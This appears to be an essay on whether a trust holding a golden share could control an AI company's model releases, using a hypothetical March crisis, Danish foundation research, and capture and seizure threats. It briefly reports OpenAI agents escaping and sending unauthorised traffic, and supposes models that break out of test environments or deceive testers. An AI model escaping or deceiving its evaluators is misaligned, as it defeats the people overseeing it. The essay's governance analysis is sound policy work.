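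Wilkins and Tucker admit that a cautious government might never oppose managers, while a corrupt one might use its board seats to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to supervise how officials vote the shares. They think waiting for a better government would take too long, and they point to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender that began modestly under President Hoover in 1932 and became a major part of Roosevelt's New Deal. But the example also shows that a public shareholder can change greatly after an election, and a future administration could use the shares for purposes their original supporters would oppose. By contrast, a new president could not redirect a purpose trust unless the law creating the trust allowed this.

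## Could the committee control an AI company in practice?

Suppose a trust holds a golden share in a privately owned AI company, and a committee of nine people decides how the trust votes. On 1 March, two weeks before the company plans to release a new model, outside testers tell the managers that the model helped people with no technical training plan an attack on the computers that run a city's water supply. The testers could not find a reliable way to make it refuse. The managers think the testers are exaggerating, because much of the help was already available online. Each week of delay would cost the company about $100 million, and a competitor will probably release a similar model in April.

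### Two weeks in March

On 1 March the committee knows nothing about the report. The testers' contract with the company forbids them to discuss their results with anyone else. Some directors may see the report, but whether they can pass it to the committee depends on the company's rules and agreements. Delaware law lets the trust, as a shareholder, inspect some company records, mainly formal ones such as board minutes. The company has five business days to answer before the trust may go to court.

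On 5 March an employee tells the committee's chair about the report. The committee meets on 8 March, hears the testers and the managers contradict each other, and asks its own expert to try the model. On 12 March, six of the nine members vote to delay the release by six weeks.

If the trust holds a veto share and the charter requires its consent to release a powerful model, the trustee can refuse. The managers might reply that the model is only an update of an existing one, or that offering it to a few hundred business customers as a "preview" is not a release. If the charter requires consent only for a sale of the company or a change of mission, the committee can only object to the release.

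If the share elects four of the seven directors, the committee has to persuade them. If two of the four agree with the managers, the board votes five to two for release. The trustee can remove those two the next day if the charter allows it to act by written consent, but the remaining directors would still vote three to two for release. To block the release, the committee needs two replacements who will join the board of an AI company at a day's notice and, after looking at the evidence, agree with the committee.

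A trustee with a floating majority has a quicker option, because it can change the bylaws as well as the board. On 13 March it adopts a bylaw requiring the board to approve any powerful model twice, thirty days apart. This delays the model until at least mid-April without requiring new directors. The managers could ask a court to strike down the bylaw on the ground that the committee is knowingly costing the other shareholders money.

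| Share | How the committee stops the release | How it could fail by 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Veto share | It refuses consent | The charter does not list releases, or the managers call this one something else |
| Board-electing share | Its directors vote for a delay | The directors disagree, and the committee has no replacements ready |
| Floating majority | It changes the bylaws or replaces the board | A court suspends the change |

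The managers might release the model anyway. A board that objects can have it switched off if it runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall it once the managers have published it for anyone to download. The holder of a veto share would therefore have to go to a judge before the model was published. With either of the other shares, the committee could keep changing the board's members until the board dismissed the chief executive, which might take longer but would not depend on a court.

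They might also obey and then leave. On 16 March the chief executive resigns in protest, and a competitor offers jobs to any staff who want to follow. An investor postpones a payment. None of the three shares helps here, because nobody needs a shareholder's permission to resign or stop investing.

### Finding out in time

The committee needed twelve of its fourteen days. It heard about the report after four days, met three days later and reached a decision four days after that, and the trustee acted the next day. If the employee had hesitated until 8 March, the model would have come out before the trustee acted. The committee would also have been too late if it had voted twice, some weeks apart, to guard against a hasty decision.

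An AI company can itself be slow to recognise a warning. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They were experts with full access to their own systems, and a committee that relied on them for information could not have known sooner.

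Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an AI company only if they have information, authority, independence and time. A golden share gives a committee authority, and a trust can give it some independence. Neither provides information or time, and a committee that meets once a month and reads what managers send it may have very little of either.

Intervening at release is also late, because by then the company has chosen what to train, which tests to run and which incidents to dismiss as minor. An accident during testing, like the escape of OpenAI's agents, may already have happened.

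In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so problems should come to light sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare these evaluators with bank supervisors, who have three further advantages: the bank cannot stop paying them, everyone knows how they will escalate a dispute, and they can freeze a product or block a dividend. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the answer, but the comparison is fair.

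The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A committee whose share gave it only one real power, dismissing the board, might likewise keep waiting for a situation bad enough to justify using it.

### Staff, money and computers

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way publicly traded companies lose their social commitments. For example, a bidder who plans to pollute might offer a high price for shares in a clean company that could earn more by polluting. Many shareholders dislike pollution, but each owns too few shares to affect the result, so each has reason to sell. Directors who want to avoid a takeover will therefore start polluting before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales's remedies shift power from ordinary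 shareholders to the board or a controlling shareholder, and a golden share held by a trust is an extreme version of this.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They limited their shareholders' power but gave valuable equity to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profits as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

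The chapter's main example is Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. After the dismissal, investors began to withdraw from a planned sale of employees' shares. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter presents its account of people's motives as partly speculative, and many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the board.

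It probably also puts too much weight on equity. Shares give staff a reason to resist a delay. A researcher with $5 million in stock would lose $250,000 if the delay cut the company's value by 5 per cent. Paying everyone in cash would weaken that motive, but staff would keep their power, which comes from being hard to replace. A brilliant researcher on a salary could still leave, and a cloud supplier with no shares could still refuse to renew a contract.

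Whether staff resist the committee may depend more on what it asks for than on how the company pays them. OpenAI's staff revolted when the board dismissed a popular chief executive, but according to the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, nobody resisted the two release delays it requested. People seem much less likely to quit over a six-week delay with published reasons. If so, a floating majority's greatest power, replacing the leadership, is also the one most likely to make staff leave in large numbers.

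Suppliers constrain the company for longer than staff do. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, estimates that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. A company with such bills needs each new model to bring in money on schedule. It would survive if the committee voted for one delay, but regular delays might leave it unable to pay for the computers it needs to train and run its models. It would then have to raise money from investors, who could ask for changes to the trust.

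### Competitors without a golden share

In the March case, the competitor's model will be available in April whatever the committee does. The managers will say that a delay would send customers to a less careful company without protecting anyone, and they may be right.

Suppose five companies are about to have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has an even chance of releasing its model before fixing the problem. The chance that at least one does is about 97 per cent. A golden share that reliably stops one company would lower this to about 94 per cent, and such shares in four of the five would lower it to 50 per cent.

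The argument is weaker when the danger comes from a fault in one model. If testers find that a model breaks out of its test environment or deceives them, stopping it removes a risk that competitors' models may not pose. The committee should therefore ask its experts whether the problem is an ability that competitors' models will soon have or a defect in this company's model.

### Capture and seizure

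A company can win over a committee without bribing anyone. Members depend on the company's experts to explain the models, come to like its managers, and may hope to work in the industry afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss the people doing the checking and who pays their pensions. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, killing 346 people, after Boeing had carried out checks on its own aircraft for the regulator.

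Outsiders would find this kind of capture hard to detect, because a captured committee looks much like a satisfied one. The Reuters trustees who accepted a majority owner, and the Yandex foundation that stayed silent in public, might have been captured or might have judged the situation correctly. Counting vetoes would not show which. It would be more useful to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, a figure that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend publishing.

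Seizure is less likely than capture but much more dangerous. Buying a majority of the votes in a company worth $1 trillion would normally cost more than $500 billion. If a trust has a floating majority, five members of a nine-person committee can decide how the trust votes. Someone who controlled those five could choose the board, which appoints the chief executive, who decides which safeguards the company's best model has and whom it serves. If AI systems become powerful enough to break into other countries' networks or run large parts of an economy, a government or a criminal group might try very hard to get those five votes.

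An attacker could control the share's votes without acquiring the share, by blackmailing committee members, threatening their families, or forging their instruction to the trustee. A charter clause that cancels the votes if anyone else acquires the share would not prevent this, because the trust would still own it.

Founders with a majority of votes, like Anthropic's, are an equally small group to target. A golden share moves this danger from a few executives, who can afford bodyguards, to a few members of the public, who usually cannot. Someone who seized a share that carries only a veto could obstruct the company and perhaps extort money from it, but could not take over its models.

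### Do people with no money at stake govern well?

Committee members would not earn more if the company prospered, and economists have usually expected people without that incentive to supervise managers badly. The best evidence on this question comes from Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the hundred largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

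The directors of these foundations typically choose their own successors, and almost nobody else can remove them. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that the directors are 64 years old on average and earn about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies earn. Yet earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies were roughly as profitable as others.

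Hansmann and Thomsen looked for the reason by comparing 110 of these companies, using accounts from 2003 to 2008. They scored each foundation on features that might help its directors judge the company objectively, such as having a separate office or outside shareholders. Each extra feature was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average return was 5 per cent.

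The most useful finding for a golden share is that companies earned 6.4 per cent on their assets when no more than two people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's, and 3.8 per cent when three or more did. Returns were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and lower when none did. A plausible explanation is that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed while the others stay independent. At the OpenAI Foundation, nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

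These results do not prove that better governance raised profits. A profitable company can more easily afford a separate office for its foundation or attract outside shareholders. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, since the boards hardly changed in those years. At 84 of the companies, governance in 1998 also predicted profits in 2003–2008, which makes it less likely that the profits came first. But a talented founder could still have left both a well-designed foundation and a good business.

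*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. After allowing for size and other differences, the foundation-owned companies borrowed less and kept their managers longer. They also had a 30 per cent chance of surviving for more than 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for the others.

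Much of the gap in survival between foundation-owned companies and others comes from selection. Founders often wait about thirty years before giving their company to a foundation, so a company that fails after ten years counts as one of the others. It is fairer to compare only companies that reached age 30. About 70 per cent of the foundation-owned ones were still going at 60, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Even this gap may exist partly because founders choose foundations for businesses that are already stable.

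Selection also affects the comparison of profits. Foreign buyers often acquire successful Danish companies and take them off the stock exchange, while foundations refuse to sell. The listed companies that remain for comparison may therefore be weaker than average. The research has a possible conflict of interest as well. In a 2019 correction, Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project.

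German results are less favorable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* finds that such companies perform somewhat worse financially than similar family firms, and that the absence of owners strengthens other groups, especially employees, which fits the argument about superstakeholders. In *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, Block, Jarchow and colleagues found that companies owned by charitable foundations did worse than those owned by foundations that support the founder's family. They suggest that people who run charities may lack the business knowledge or motivation to supervise managers. A committee of the public would resemble the charities more than the families.

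The closest parallel to a share created by law, and the least encouraging, is Denmark's 1988 decision to let cooperative savings banks convert into companies controlled by foundations. Seventeen converted, and only six survived until 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision. The banks had performed only moderately well before, so foundation control may not have caused their failure. But the law had required most of each foundation's directors to come from the bank's own board, a rule Denmark abolished in 2011.

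The Danish foundations are therefore some evidence that unpaid or modestly paid people can look after a business, but not that they would sacrifice its profits to protect strangers. Most of these foundations exist to keep a company successful, so their directors rarely have to make that choice. Thomsen and colleagues also advise against forcing companies into foundation ownership, partly because it suits businesses that can pay for most of their own growth. Leading AI companies, by contrast, depend heavily on outside money.

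### What the remedies would cost

Most of the failures in the March case have a partial remedy, but each one costs money, speed or secrecy.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Managers decide what the committee hears | A right to inspect models, test results and incident reports; testers report to the committee and the company at the same time | More people can leak secrets |
| Testers depend on the company for work | Several companies pay evaluators through an independent fund | 40 evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year |
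| The committee acts too late | A bad test result stops a release automatically | False alarms |
| Staff and investors leave | Pay linked to safety; a cash reserve | Lower returns, and some staff prefer other employers |
| A cloud supplier applies pressure | Contracts with several suppliers, which cannot cancel because of a safety delay | Higher prices |
| The company captures the committee | Fixed terms; only a court or a new citizens' jury can remove a member; no jobs in the industry for some years afterwards | Bad members are hard to remove, and fewer experts apply |
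| Someone seizes the share | Different bodies stop models and choose directors | Deadlock |
| Competitors carry on | The same terms at several companies | Slow negotiations and possible trouble under competition law |

A safety committee on the company's board could keep the public committee informed about the company. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee with three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. It would follow the latest research, design rules for the company and arrange regular audits, much as audit committees oversee the accounts of listed companies. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would burden young companies but think the risks justify it.

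Their committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so it could not have stopped the March release by itself. They also suggest that the American venture capital association publish a list of candidates, which would give the investors' trade body some influence over who supervises the companies those investors fund. The proposal would work better if the trust chose the three directors and they had to report any serious warning to the public committee within a day.

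Automatic triggers would save the most time. If the charter had said that a finding like the testers' stops a release for four weeks, the model would have been on hold from 1 March, before the public committee had heard of it. Stock exchanges use the same idea when they suspend trading after a sudden fall in prices. If the company released twelve models a year and the tests wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe ones, it would have a false alarm about every twenty months. At $100 million a week, these four-week stops would cost an average of up to $240 million a year. Managers would also have a reason to choose tests that their models pass, so the evaluators should choose the tests. The committee should be able to lift a mistaken stop early.

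The problem of staff and investors is harder to solve with legal drafting. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and some dangers might appear only after employees had received the shares. The chapter also describes low-interest loans that convert into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute the holdings of those who pushed for the change. Few lenders would accept low returns on the sums that AI companies need. A cash reserve is simpler, but a company that spends $2 billion a month would need $12 billion to last six months without new investment.

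Splitting the share's powers is the best protection against seizure. One committee could pause a release alone, but replacing the board would also require the agreement of a second committee with different members, staff and meeting places. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of gaining control of either committee, and the two attempts were independent, the chance of controlling both would be 1 per cent. The same rule would also block some justified dismissals. If each committee independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting one, both would do so only 64 per cent of the time. Pausing should stay easy, because a mistaken pause does less harm than a hostile takeover, but one committee should not be able to renew its own pause indefinitely.

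Applying the same terms to several companies is the only remedy that deals with competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a binding power to stop releases should take effect only after a set number of companies have signed up, as many treaties do. No company would then have to go first, but none would be bound while the others were deciding. They also expect that an unwilling company could withdraw or move its work abroad, so they think legislation would eventually have to replace the contract. Each company should have its own trust and committee, since a single trust with shares in all of them would be even more worth capturing. If the competitor in the March case had been under the same rule, it too would have had to fix its model before releasing it in April, and the managers would have lost their best argument against waiting.
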